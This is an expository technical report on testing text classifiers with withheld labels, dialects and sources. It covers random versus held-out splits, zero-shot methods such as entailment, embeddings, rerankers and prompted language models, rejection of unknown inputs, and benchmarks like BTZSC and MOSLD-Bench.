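# Testing text classifiers on unseen labels and unseen dialects

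## What is withheld, and why

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, whose names are called labels. Spam filters and news taggers are text classifiers, and so is the software that routes customer messages at a bank or an airline. In customer service the categories are usually intents, the things a customer may want done. Developers normally build a classifier by machine learning, from examples that people have already labelled.

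*A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained on messages labelled with two intents, "book flight" and "check weather". A closed classifier can output only labels from its training data, so it puts every text from a missing category into one of the categories it has. If a customer asks the assistant to play music, the classifier labels the request as a flight booking or a weather query, and the label does not show that the request fits neither.

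Another customer makes an ordinary request but writes in dialect. "Is it raining today?" is "Regnet es heute" in standard German and "Regnts heinte" in South Tyrolean. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) trained a German intent classifier only on messages in standard German. They fitted a small logistic regression classifier to the internal representation of each sentence in a general language model, Llama-2-7B, whose parameters they left fixed. With the same intents throughout, it classified 94.2% of new standard German messages correctly, compared with 67.6% of South Tyrolean, 62.8% of Bavarian and 53.0% of Swiss German messages. Spelling is part of the problem. Llama splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and it keeps "heute" whole but splits "heinte" in two.

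### What a random split measures

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts: a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to choose the settings that control training, and a test set to measure the finished model's performance (Züfle, 2023, *Latent Feature-Based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*). A random split assigns each example to one of these sets by chance. This method assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no example depends on another and that all examples, including those that arrive after launch, come from the same probability distribution.

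If future messages resemble the collected data, the test score is a fair forecast. Shuffling can make the test set resemble the training set, but it can't make either set resemble next year's messages. The assistant's data contained no music requests and no Swiss German, so a random split contains none either, and the score only measures performance on the kinds of messages already collected.

The other half of the assumption, independence, often fails as well. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of classifiers that sort purchase records into product categories, describes a random split as "mostly a memory test". After a random shuffle of two corpora, 60.7% of test rows in one and 61.2% in the other had an item text that was already in the training set, because people buy the same things again. A grouped split, which keeps matching rows on the same side, reduced the share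 to zero. Social media data can have a similar problem. Züfle cites work showing that hate speech classifiers did well partly because the same users had written posts in both the training and test sets.

A model can also score highly without exact repetition, by interpolating between training examples that resemble the test examples, as Larson and Shah (2026) note in *Splytters*, a software library for dividing data. On CLINC-150, a collection of messages with 150 intents, a simple classifier scored 97.7 on a random split and between 4.3 and 18.8 points lower on splits designed to keep similar messages from appearing in both training and test. Dissimilarity alone does not make a test hard, though. One of their splits of SST-2, a set of sentences labelled for sentiment, put short sentences in training and longer ones in the test. A second classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly,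 yet accuracy on sentiment did not fall, since length had little to do with the task.

Random splits also hide what a classifier has learned. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. The genuine articles all came from one news agency, Reuters, whose name appears in 99.21% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score very well by detecting Reuters articles, without assessing whether they are true. After Verma removed the agency's name, a subject field that gave the answer away and thousands of duplicates, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The classifier could still use editorial style, which was spread over so many words that F1 was 0.926 even after the 1,000 most heavily weighted words were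 deleted. A random split cannot expose this, because the test articles have the same style as the training articles. On LIAR, a separately built set of short fact-checked claims, the same classifiers ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. House style may not explain the whole drop, since the claims are also much shorter than news articles, but little of the original score had to do with truth.

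Random splits are still reasonable for some purposes, such as when a company expects next month's messages to look like last month's. Researchers disagree about which splits to use. Larson and Shah recount that Gorman and Bedrick (2019) objected to single fixed splits because they can produce misleading rankings of systems, and recommended repeated random splits instead, while Søgaard and colleagues (2021) thought random splits were too easy to be the default. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that no single split is always right and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

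### Withholding a label, a dialect or a source

A held-out split divides the data by a rule instead of at random. The designer chooses a property and keeps every text that has it out of the training set. For text classifiers, the property is usually a label, a dialect or a source.

Where the designer withholds labels, the notation of Pappas and Henderson (2018), in *GILE*, is convenient. Y_s is the set of seen labels, those with labelled examples in the training data, and Y_u is the set of unseen labels, those without. The sets do not overlap, and together they make up the whole label set Y:

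Y_s ∩ Y_u = ∅  and  Y_s ∪ Y_u = Y

For the assistant, Y_s contains "book flight" and "check weather", and Y_u contains "play music". A label is unseen if it has no labelled training examples, though the word "music" may still appear in the training texts. A conventional classifier cannot output an unseen label, because it has separate weights for each label and training never sets the weights of a label without examples. Testing on Y_u therefore only makes sense for classifiers that work from the label's name or description.

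When a dialect is withheld, the classifier trains only on texts in the standard variety and is tested with the same labels on texts in the dialect. The dialect gap is the score on the standard variety minus the score on the dialect. For the German intent classifier, the gap was 26.6 points for South Tyrolean, 31.4 for Bavarian and 41.2 for Swiss German.

A source is where a batch of texts came from, such as a publisher, a website or an existing dataset. Sources differ in style and in what people use language for. El-Haj (2026), in *Arabic Financial NLP*, observes that the risk section of a company report records losses that may never happen, a news story describes one that did, and a customer's message may ask for help with a pending payment. A classifier trained on one of these sources that labels all three "negative" would miss the difference between a possible loss, an actual loss and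 a request. Many ordinary test sets come from the same sources as the training data, so a classifier can score well by learning patterns peculiar to a dataset. For classifiers that detect malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.997 to 0.912 when the test set came from a dataset absent from training.

In practice the three are hard to separate. If all the Swiss German messages in a collection come from one forum, a test on Swiss German is also a test on that forum. The fake news corpus is an extreme case because all its genuine articles come from Reuters, so withholding that source would also withhold the label. Verma had to withhold topics instead and use another corpus for a firmer check.

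A challenge set consists of test texts that the designer picks or writes to probe one suspected weakness, whereas a held-out split uses ordinary test texts and the designer controls only what the training set lacks. HANS, a well-known example, tests whether models can decide if one sentence follows from another, using cases in which a shortcut that models tend to take gives the wrong answer. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) contrasts such sets with test sets drawn from text corpora, which follow the natural frequency of language and are suited to measuring average performance. A score of 60% on a challenge set does not mean that the system will fail on 40% of real messages, because the hard cases may be rare in real use. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the purpose of such sets as diagnosing which kinds of input a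 system still gets wrong. A dialect test can use a held-out split of real messages from Bavarian customers or a challenge set of sentences written around one feature of Bavarian grammar.

### New categories, scarce labels and two settings

The most common practical reason to withhold labels is that new categories keep appearing. Costache and colleagues mention news about COVID-19, which no topic classifier built before December 2019 had a label for, and author identification systems, which constantly encounter new authors. Withholding a category that already has labelled examples simulates the arrival of a new one and lets designers score the classifier, which they couldn't do with a new category that had no labelled texts.

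Labelled data are also scarce for most categories and most dialects. One dataset in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) has labels for situations such as a need for water, shelter or medical assistance, and was originally intended for detecting them where no annotated data exist. For dialects, Srivastava and Chiang note that large language models train mainly on standardised text, and that most methods of adapting them to a dialect need data from that dialect. For many dialects, the realistic question is how well a classifier does zero-shot, without any labelled examples in the dialect.

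Classification from label names alone is older than today's language models. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues called it dataless classification in *Importance of Semantic Representation* (2008). Their method represented both the text and the label names by their associations with Wikipedia articles, then chose the label closest to the text. On ten two-way choices between internet newsgroups, it averaged 85.29% accuracy, compared with 71.71% for a conventional classifier trained on ten labelled examples and 92.41% for one trained on 100. Most pairs covered very different subjects, such as baseball and politics, and the researchers first expanded abbreviated label names such as "mac" into full words. They expected trouble with close pairs, such as Christianity and religion in general. Tests on written dialects came later. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025)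 traces such tests for intent classification back to xSID, a 2021 dataset.

By 2019, researchers were testing classifiers on unseen labels with different data and rules, which made results hard to compare. Yin and colleagues tried to fix this with a benchmark, and named two settings.

- In the partially unseen setting ("label-partially-unseen"), the classifier trains on labelled texts for Y_s and must then choose among all of Y. Both sets of labels describe the same aspect of a text, for example its topic. With ten topics from the question site Yahoo, training covers five and the test covers ten.
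- In the fully unseen setting ("label-fully-unseen"), there are no labelled examples for any label of the task. The classifier may have trained on other material, but not on the task it faces.

The partially unseen and fully unseen settings use the same test texts, so the difference in scores directly measures how much labelled examples for half the topics help. A company that adds one intent to an assistant already in service is in the partially unseen setting, where the old labels compete with the new one for every message. The fully unseen setting applies when, for example, a relief agency needs a classifier for an unexpected kind of emergency. Yin and colleagues considered this setting more realistic because there is no natural limit to the labels people might want to apply to a text.

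Both settings still supply the names of the unseen labels at test time. In an open-set test, some texts fit none of the listed labels, and the right answer for them is "unknown". The music request at the start of this report is an open-set case until someone adds "play music" to the list, after which it is a case of an unseen label.

### Where these tests stand among tests of generalisation

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers that test language models on data unlike their training data. Their GenBench taxonomy classifies each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, the type of shift between training and test data, how that shift arose, and the stage of the model's development at which the shift occurs.

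The axis for type of shift has a mathematical definition. For a text x and a label y, the joint probability splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which texts occur, and p(y | x) describes which label is right for a given text. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes between training and test. In what GenBench calls a label shift, only p(y | x) changes, which is not the same as withholding a label. In a full shift, both change.

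A dialect test is normally a covariate shift. The South Tyrolean question about rain looks different from the standard German one but has the same intent. This type of generalisation is across domains, and Hupkes and colleagues give Standard American and African-American English as an example. Sometimes a dialect also changes the right answer. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a shopper ordering red pants, which means trousers to an American and underwear to a British customer. If the labels are product categories, the same words need different labels, so p(y | x) has shifted.

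Withheld labels fit less neatly, because GenBench has no category for them on the axis of generalisation types. Its formulas nevertheless show what happens in the partially unseen setting. The training data are the full data restricted to texts whose label is in Y_s, so for a seen label y

p_train(y | x) = p(y | x) / p(Y_s | x)

where p(Y_s | x) is the probability that the right label for x is one of the seen ones. For an unseen label p_train(y | x) is zero. Suppose that of all customers who write "something for a rainy day", 80% want music and 20% want the forecast. With "play music" withheld, only the 20% remain in the training data, and there the message means "check weather" every time. Plain music requests disappear from training altogether, so p(x) changes as well. The shift is full, and training has pushed the classifier towards the seen labels on exactly the texts where an unseen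 label is right.

The fully unseen setting is closest to what GenBench calls generalisation across tasks. Hupkes and colleagues describe a common workaround in which the developer writes the task and the label names into the input, as in a prompt to a large language model, so that changing the labels changes the input text.

On the axis for how a shift arises, dialects and sources usually give natural shifts, between collections that already differed. Withheld labels give an artificial partition of natural data, because the designer splits a single collection, for example by withholding five of Yahoo's ten topics. The designer's control depends on the remaining axis, the stage at which the shift occurs. With a small classifier trained for the task, the shift lies between its training and test data, and the designer can inspect both. With a prompted language model, it lies between the test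 data and a very large body of pretraining text, which is often unpublished. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when researchers don't check that it exists, and found that the share of such studies had grown over the preceding five years.

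## What a classifier can do with a category it was never trained on

If a user asks a flight-and-weather assistant to play music, the assistant should answer "unknown" until "play music" is on its list of categories, and "play music" afterwards. If the developers want the assistant to extend the list itself, it should instead collect such requests and propose a new category for them. A conventional classifier can do none of these three tasks.

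### Why a fixed output cannot name a new label

A conventional neural classifier turns a text into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and then computes one score, called a logit, for each training label y:

z_y = w_y · h + b_y

Each label y has its own weights, w_y and b_y. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(z_y) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the labels.

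A developer could add weights for "play music", but if the training data has no music requests, every example lowers that label's score. The label's name doesn't help either, because such classifiers store labels as index numbers, as Yin and colleagues point out. If the developer renamed "book flight" to "play music", the network's outputs would stay the same.

Writing labels as words instead of numbers does not ensure that a classifier can predict a label missing from its training data. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* with GPT-2 Large, a language model that is small by current standards. In what they call a direct model, GPT-2 reads a film review and the program compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as the next words. They removed one label at random, drew 16 training examples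 from the rest and tuned the model in four ways, from learning a short artificial prompt to updating every parameter. No direct model could predict the missing label. The sentiment set SST-2 has only two labels, so all 16 examples had the same one, and all four tuned models scored 50.2%, about what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Before tuning, the same GPT-2 had scored 80.3%, with a correction for how common each label phrase is in general.

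Min and colleagues also tested a channel model, which runs in the opposite direction. By Bayes' rule,

P(label | text) = P(text | label) · P(label) / P(text)

P(text) is the same for every label, so if all labels are assumed to be equally likely, only P(text | label) matters. The channel model compares how probable the review is after "It was great" with how probable it is after "It was terrible". Because the label is part of the input, training on positive reviews does not teach the model to avoid the negative phrase. With the same one-label training data, the channel model scored 85.5%. But on TREC, a set of questions with six labels, full fine-tuning scored 50.8% and the channel model 34.3%, because a direct model can still do well on the five labels left in its training data.

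### Scoring a label by its name

The methods now in common use also put the label's name or description into the model's input, so adding a label requires only a new name or description. Suppose a customer writes "Put on something cheerful for a rainy day", and the candidate labels are "book flight", "check weather" and "play music". Only "play music" has no training examples. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) uses the formulas below to compare four families of models. The numbers are invented for illustration.

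Entailment is the approach that Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019. It relies on models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The text serves as the first sentence, and a template such as "this text is about sports" turns the label into the second. For the assistant, the second sentence could be "The customer wants to play music". The model outputs three logits, for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the score is the log-odds of entailment against the other two:

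s = z_ent − log(exp(z_neut) + exp(z_contra))

With logits of 2.1, 0.6 and −1.0, the bracket is 1.82 + 0.37 = 2.19, its logarithm is 0.78, and s is 1.32. The probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), is 0.79. The program repeats this for the other labels and picks the label with the highest probability.

An embedding model converts any text into a vector, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The program computes one vector u for the request and one vector v for each label description, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

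cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The classifier picks the closest label. Because the model encodes the request without reference to any label, a strong word like "rainy" can pull the vector towards the weather, and the margin in the example is small. The method takes little compute, though, because the program encodes each label once and then each new text needs only a single pass through the model. An entailment model needs one pass for each pair of text and label, or 77 passes per message for a bank with 77 intents.

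Rerankers come from search engines, where they re-score documents by their relevance to a query. For classification, the text is the query and the label descriptions are the documents. The Qwen3 rerankers are language models whose prompt allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer to whether the document meets the requirements. The score uses the logits v of those two words:

p_yes = exp(v_yes) / (exp(v_yes) + exp(v_no))

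Logits of 3.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no" give 0.88 for "play music".

With a prompted language model, all the candidates go into one prompt as lettered options, together with an instruction to answer with one letter. The program reads the logits of the option letters, ignores the rest of the vocabulary and applies a softmax over the K candidates:

p(y_k | x) = exp(v_k) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_K))

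If the letters for flight, weather and music have logits of 1.0, 3.0 and 4.5, the exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 90.02. Their sum is 112.82, so the probabilities are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80.

| Candidate label | Entailment probability | Cosine similarity | Reranker's p_yes | Softmax over letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book flight | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| check weather | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
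| play music | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

All four methods choose "play music". If a developer deletes that label and the other two logits stay the same, the softmax runs over two letters, and the probability of "check weather" rises from 0.18 to 20.09 / 22.80 = 0.88, although the request hasn't changed. A softmax probability measures how a label compares with the other options, not how well it fits the text. The entailment model and the reranker score each label separately, so their scores for "check weather" stay at 0.22 and 0.20, which suggests that neither remaining label is right.

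The wording of the label matters a great deal. When Yin and colleagues used label names in their templates, an entailment model scored 44.9% on ten topics from Yahoo, but it scored only 14.5% when they used dictionary definitions. In their data on emergencies, the models recognised needs for water, shelter and food well, but did poorly on "infrastructure" and "regime change", perhaps because those labels are abstract.

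In their partially unseen setting, with five of the ten topics in training, earlier training on entailment raised the score on unseen topics from 44.3% to 52.1% and lowered the score on seen topics from 72.6% to 70.9%. In the fully unseen setting, a combination of entailment models reached 45.7%, compared with 10% for always choosing one topic. Training on one kind of category helped mainly with labels of that kind. A model trained on Wikipedia articles and their categories did better than the entailment models on topics, at 52.1%, but worse on emergencies, with an F1 of 27.7 against their 38.0.

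### How well the methods do on BTZSC

Before BTZSC, most zero-shot benchmarks covered only one of these families or a few datasets. MTEB, the standard benchmark for embedding models, is not zero-shot because its classification test trains a small classifier on labelled examples. For BTZSC, Aarab, of the European Central Bank, ran 38 models on 22 public English datasets: eleven for topic, six for sentiment, three for intent and two for emotion. The datasets have 2 to 77 labels each, and their texts range from eight-token commands to film reviews of almost 300 tokens. Aarab gave every model the same label descriptions, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", and did not adjust them for any model or dataset. The main score is the unweighted average of macro F1 across the 22 datasets.

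The best model of each family, with a plain encoder for comparison, scored as follows.

| Family and best model | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Language model (Mistral-Nemo) | 12 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model (GTE-large) | 434 million | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
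| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 304 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Encoder without further training (BERT-large) | 340 million | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

BERT-large, which was not trained to match texts to descriptions, was close to useless on intent and emotion, so comparing a general language model's vectors is not enough to make it a zero-shot classifier. Size helped some families of models more than others. Embedding models levelled off at about 0.60 to 0.62, and the Qwen3 embedding model scored only 0.59 with 8 billion parameters, against 0.58 with 0.6 billion. Language models improved steeply, from 0.28 at 270 million parameters to between 0.65 and 0.67 for the best models of 4 to 12 billion. Training also mattered, since two other language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters scored only 0.43.

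The overall average hides large differences between tasks. The best reranker's scores range from 0.98 on Yelp reviews to 0.33 on party manifestos with 56 policy categories. It scored 0.69 on Banking77, whose 77 intents are the closest match to a company's message router. The topic datasets make up half the average, and seven of those eleven are two-way decisions. Six are about whether a text is offensive or toxic, and the seventh is about whether a summary is faithful to its article. The best reranker scored 0.36 on the seventh, while always giving the same answer on a balanced two-way set scores 0.33. For a developer with a list of intents, the reranker's 24-point lead over the language model in the intent column is more relevant than its 5-point lead overall.

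Aarab left out models above 12 billion parameters because the study was about fast, cheap classifiers, so it provides little evidence about the strongest language models. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 14 test sets covering sentiment, genre and topic in English and five South Slavic languages. The language models received a task description and label definitions but no examples. The study compared them with smaller classifiers fine-tuned for each task, two of them on roughly 13,000 and 30,000 labelled texts. The average rank across the test sets, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, was 2.29 for GPT-5, 2.36 for GPT-4o, 3.21 for the fine-tuned classifiers and 3.50 for Gemini.

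The strongest zero-shot models did about as well as classifiers trained on thousands of examples, but results varied by task. Most of the language models matched or beat the fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, a task that needs little explanation. On genre and topic, the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of them, probably because annotators had followed detailed guidelines that a short definition cannot convey. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may well do better, although GPT-5 did not beat the older GPT-4o on every test set. GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds per parliamentary speech, compared with 0.02 seconds for the fine-tuned classifier.

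These models wrote their answers freely, so they could give labels outside the list, whereas Aarab read off the probabilities of the option letters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the weakest model in the comparison, gave non-existent labels for 8% of the news articles, and four other models did so for less than 1%. In a test with a fixed list, such an answer is scored as an error even if the invented label describes the text well.

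### Rejecting a text as unknown

BTZSC cannot show whether a model would detect that no label fits, because every text in it has a correct label on the list. Testing for this requires an open-set test such as CLINC-150, an early example for assistants, which includes out-of-scope messages that belong to none of its intents. The emotion and emergency datasets of Yin and colleagues have a "none" label, which covers 2,000 of the 16,000 emotion test texts. Their entailment models can assign it when no other label follows from the text.

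The simplest way to build such a classifier is to reject a text when the highest probability falls below a threshold. The music request shows the weakness of this method, since with only two labels left the softmax gave "check weather" 0.88. Another method uses the energy score, computed from the logits z_j of the seen labels:

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N))

Texts from seen categories tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. A text with logits of 1.0 and 3.0 has an energy of −3.1, while one with logits of 6.0 and 8.0 has an energy of −8.1. Both texts get softmax probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on their overall size, so a threshold between −3.1 and −8.1 would reject the first text and accept the second.

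Someone has to choose the threshold, and Costache and colleagues explain in their survey that the right value depends on how many texts from new categories will arrive, which nobody knows beforehand. If the threshold is too strict, the classifier labels ordinary messages "unknown", and if it is too lenient, it files new requests under old labels. Because of this tradeoff, the share of new texts that a classifier catches is not enough to judge it. An open-set test must also measure accuracy on the seen categories, since a classifier that rejects everything catches every new text.

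Some developers avoid the threshold by training with an extra "background" category, made up of texts that belong to none of the real categories. This works only to the extent that those texts resemble the unfamiliar texts the classifier later receives. Others look for outliers, for example by comparing a text's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own.

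Outlier detection can also mistake an unfamiliar dialect for an unknown category. Costache and colleagues distinguish a semantic shift, the appearance of new categories, from a background shift, a change in something unrelated to the category, such as formality. A detector may react to either. If it has seen only standard German, it could reject a Swiss German question about the weather as an unknown intent, even though "check weather" is one of the known intents. A test cannot reveal this mistake if all its messages with known intents are in standard German.

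### Proposing a new category

Rejected texts accumulate until somebody sorts them. A system that sorts them itself has to group them and name each group without a list of candidate names.

*Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models* (Simig, Petroni and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the naming step. Its model, GROOV, reads a product description and writes the category labels as text, so it can write labels that are absent from its training data. From about 13,000 Amazon categories, the researchers picked 1,000 at random and moved every product with any of them into the test set. This also removed other categories from training, which brought the number of unseen labels to 1,870. If we count only the first new label GROOV wrote for each product, it produced 23.9% of the unseen labels at least once. Matched product by product, those first new labels recovered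 only 6.6% of the unseen labels that belonged on the products.

When GROOV found a missing label, 89% of the time it had copied a phrase from the description, sometimes making it plural, as in "Kitchen Sinks". In the other cases it combined information, as in "Patio Furniture Sets". Exact matching underrates such a system, because "Kids' books" counts as wrong if the official label is "Children's books". Simig and colleagues therefore checked 142 new labels by hand. They found 65% sensible, and 26% both sensible and informative enough to add something to the existing list. Someone maintaining the catalogue could use these suggestions but would need to check them first.

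*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process, from detecting texts on new topics to sorting later texts into those topics. It contains 960,438 texts in 12 languages, mostly news articles, with 10 to 14 topics per language. A system trains on four topics and is then tested on three sets in turn, each of which keeps all the earlier topics and adds new ones. In English, the number of topics grows from 4 to 7, 10 and finally 14. The system may learn from the unlabelled test texts, but it never receives the names or number of the new topics.

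As a baseline, Costache and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model for each language on the four known topics and then froze it. Their own method starts from the same model and repeats four steps at each stage:

1. It computes the energy score of every text and sets aside the 15% with the highest energy.
2. It groups these texts by their internal representations, trying between two and eight groups and keeping the number that separates them best.
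3. It extracts ten keywords for each group, favouring words that the other groups lack.
4. It adds each group to the label list and retrains on the 40% of its texts that lie closest to the keywords.

To score the result, a program finds the best one-to-one pairing between the keywords and the true topic names. The benchmark reports accuracy over all texts, over the four known topics and over the new topics. The table gives results for four languages, in per cent. The frozen model scores zero on new topics by construction.

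| Language | Known topics, frozen model, third test | Known topics, after retraining, third test | New topics, after retraining, first test | New topics, after retraining, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.7 | 92.1 | 85.9 | 29.3 |
| English | 99.9 | 90.9 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Japanese | 93.6 | 78.1 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Romanian | 96.7 | 94.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The Romanian system kept 94.4% accuracy on the known topics but found almost nothing new, so a good score on one group of topics doesn't predict a good score on the other. Discovery also lowers accuracy on the known topics, by 15.5 points in Japanese. Over all the Turkish texts, the frozen model scored higher than the retrained one in the first test, 51.8% against 50.7%, but this overall figure mostly reflects the mix of texts. In English, a classifier limited to four of 14 equally common topics can score at most 4/14, or 28.6%,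 and the frozen model scored 28.5%.

The scores do not show which step failed. The 15% cut-off may be at fault. In the first English test, three of the seven topics are new and make up about 43% of the texts, so the method sets aside too few. In another collection, the same cut-off could set aside too many. The step that pairs keywords with topic names may also be at fault, because a well-formed group with misleading keywords can be paired with the wrong topic, and its texts then count as errors.

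Costache and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, but only on the first French and Turkish tests because of the cost. They gave it the four known topics and told it to find and name the others, then used a second prompt to have it sort the texts. In French it scored 71.3% overall, compared with 88.9% for the small retrained model. In Turkish it scored 45.4%, below even the frozen baseline, although it had immediately proposed nearly all the original topic names. Costache and colleagues attribute those names to knowledge from pretraining, not to discovery in the test texts.

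## Choosing which labels to withhold

There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten Yahoo topics as the unseen ones. Yin and colleagues used two of these splits, and the same method's accuracy on unseen topics differed by 9.4 points between them. A score on unseen labels therefore depends partly on which labels the designer withholds. Designers can withhold a random subset, each half of the labels in turn, one label at a time, a whole branch of a hierarchy, or whole datasets.

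### Random subsets, swapped halves and single labels

Drawing the withheld labels at random keeps the designer from picking ones that suit a method. This is the usual procedure in open-set tests of intent classifiers, where researchers keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and treat all other messages as unknown. The share of known intents makes a large difference to the scores. On Banking77, which has 77 banking intents, *Beyond the Known* (2024) reports that a detector called UniNL had an F1 on unknown messages of 93.0 with 25% of the intents known, 81.2 with 50% and 73.3 with 75%. The detector in *DROID* (2025) also scored lower as the share rose, with 94.2, 90.0 and 86.3.

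Much of this decline is arithmetic. If a share p of the test messages is unknown, a classifier that always answers "unknown" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If all intents are equally common, a classifier that labels every input as unknown gets an F1 score of 86 on the unknown class when 75% of the intents are unknown, and 40 when 25% are. UniNL scored 93.0 in the first setting, only 7 points higher, and 73.3 in the second, 33 points higher.

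Withholding labels at random also tends to leave related labels in the training data. CLINC-150 has ten domains with 15 intents each, so withholding a random quarter of the intents leaves about 11 known ones in an average domain. The test then contains new intents but hardly ever a new domain. When texts have several labels, a random draw can also remove more than the designer picked, as happened with the Amazon categories that Simig and colleagues withheld.

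Results can depend on which labels are withheld, and repeating an experiment reveals this only if the labels change between runs. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) repeats each experiment five times but describes keeping the intents consistent. When runs share their intents, the variation between them comes only from training. MOSLD-Bench fixes four known topics per language, and the main text by Costache and colleagues gives no rule for choosing them. Their method did far better on new topics in French than in Romanian, and the choice of topics may explain part of that gap.

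Withholding each half of the labels in turn makes the results depend less on a lucky choice of labels. Yin and colleagues split the Yahoo topics into two groups of five, trained one model on each group, and tested both models on all ten topics, so each topic was seen by one model and unseen by the other. They wanted to prevent a method from doing well merely by fitting one set of labels. The test is harsh because few working classifiers have to handle as many new labels as old ones. It also gives only two results, which may differ widely.

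A leave-one-out test is closer to the situation of a company that adds one intent to a working assistant. The designer trains the classifier once for each label, leaving out that label's examples, and checks whether it can still assign the label. For Banking77 that means 77 training runs. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because, with 77 equally common intents, missing every message for the withheld one lowers it by only 1.3 points. The score that matters is accuracy on the withheld label, but it rests on about 40 test messages. At 50% accuracy its standard error is √(0.25/40), or about 8 points, so only the average over many withheld labels is reliable.

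The leave-one-out test can be too easy because the classifier learns nearly everything about how bank customers write from the other 76 intents. It can also be too hard because the classifier must choose between the new label and all 76 trained labels for every message.

### Whole branches and whole datasets

Many label sets form a tree. *Metric Learning for Dynamic Text Classification* (2019) shows the tree for 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of internet posts. "Sports" contains baseball and hockey, and "computer" contains graphics, two kinds of Windows, PC hardware and Mac hardware. If the designer withholds only hockey, the classifier still learns about sport from the baseball posts, but withholding the whole sports branch leaves it with no examples of sport.

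Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Pretrained Models for Zero-shot Multi-label Text Classification*, treated every child of an unseen label as unseen too. Otherwise, a review labelled "Bike Repair" could stay in training and teach the classifier about the supposedly unseen parent label, "Local Services". Their datasets had 466 seen and 71 unseen labels for Yelp reviews, 122 and 28 for research abstracts, and 243 and 93 for shopping queries. An unseen label can still have a seen parent, because the rule applies only to children.

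A designer who ignores the label tree may get a very uneven test. In the image collection ImageNet, according to *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020), the "carnivore" branch has very few unseen classes, while "woody plant" has many unseen classes and no seen ones. The classes in branches like "woody plant" appeared very hard to predict, so an average over both kinds of branch doesn't represent performance on either.

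When labels form a hierarchy, the depth of the withheld labels also matters. *Zero-Shot Hierarchical Classification on the Common Procurement Vocabulary Taxonomy* (2024) tests a zero-shot model on the product codes that public bodies in the European Union attach to their contracts. Its test set had 22 classes missing from the training set, and the model did about as well on them as on the others. But scores fell at deeper, more specific levels of the tree, and they fell faster for unseen classes. A test that withholds only broad labels would therefore overestimate performance on unseen specific ones.

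The largest unit a designer can withhold is a dataset with all its labels. In *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification*, Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2023) combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark called UTCD. Nine are for training and nine for testing, and each group has three datasets each for sentiment, intent and topic. A BERT classifier that judged each pair of text and label averaged 81.9% on new texts from the training datasets and 53.2% on the withheld datasets. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they trained were no larger than GPT-2 with 345 million parameters.

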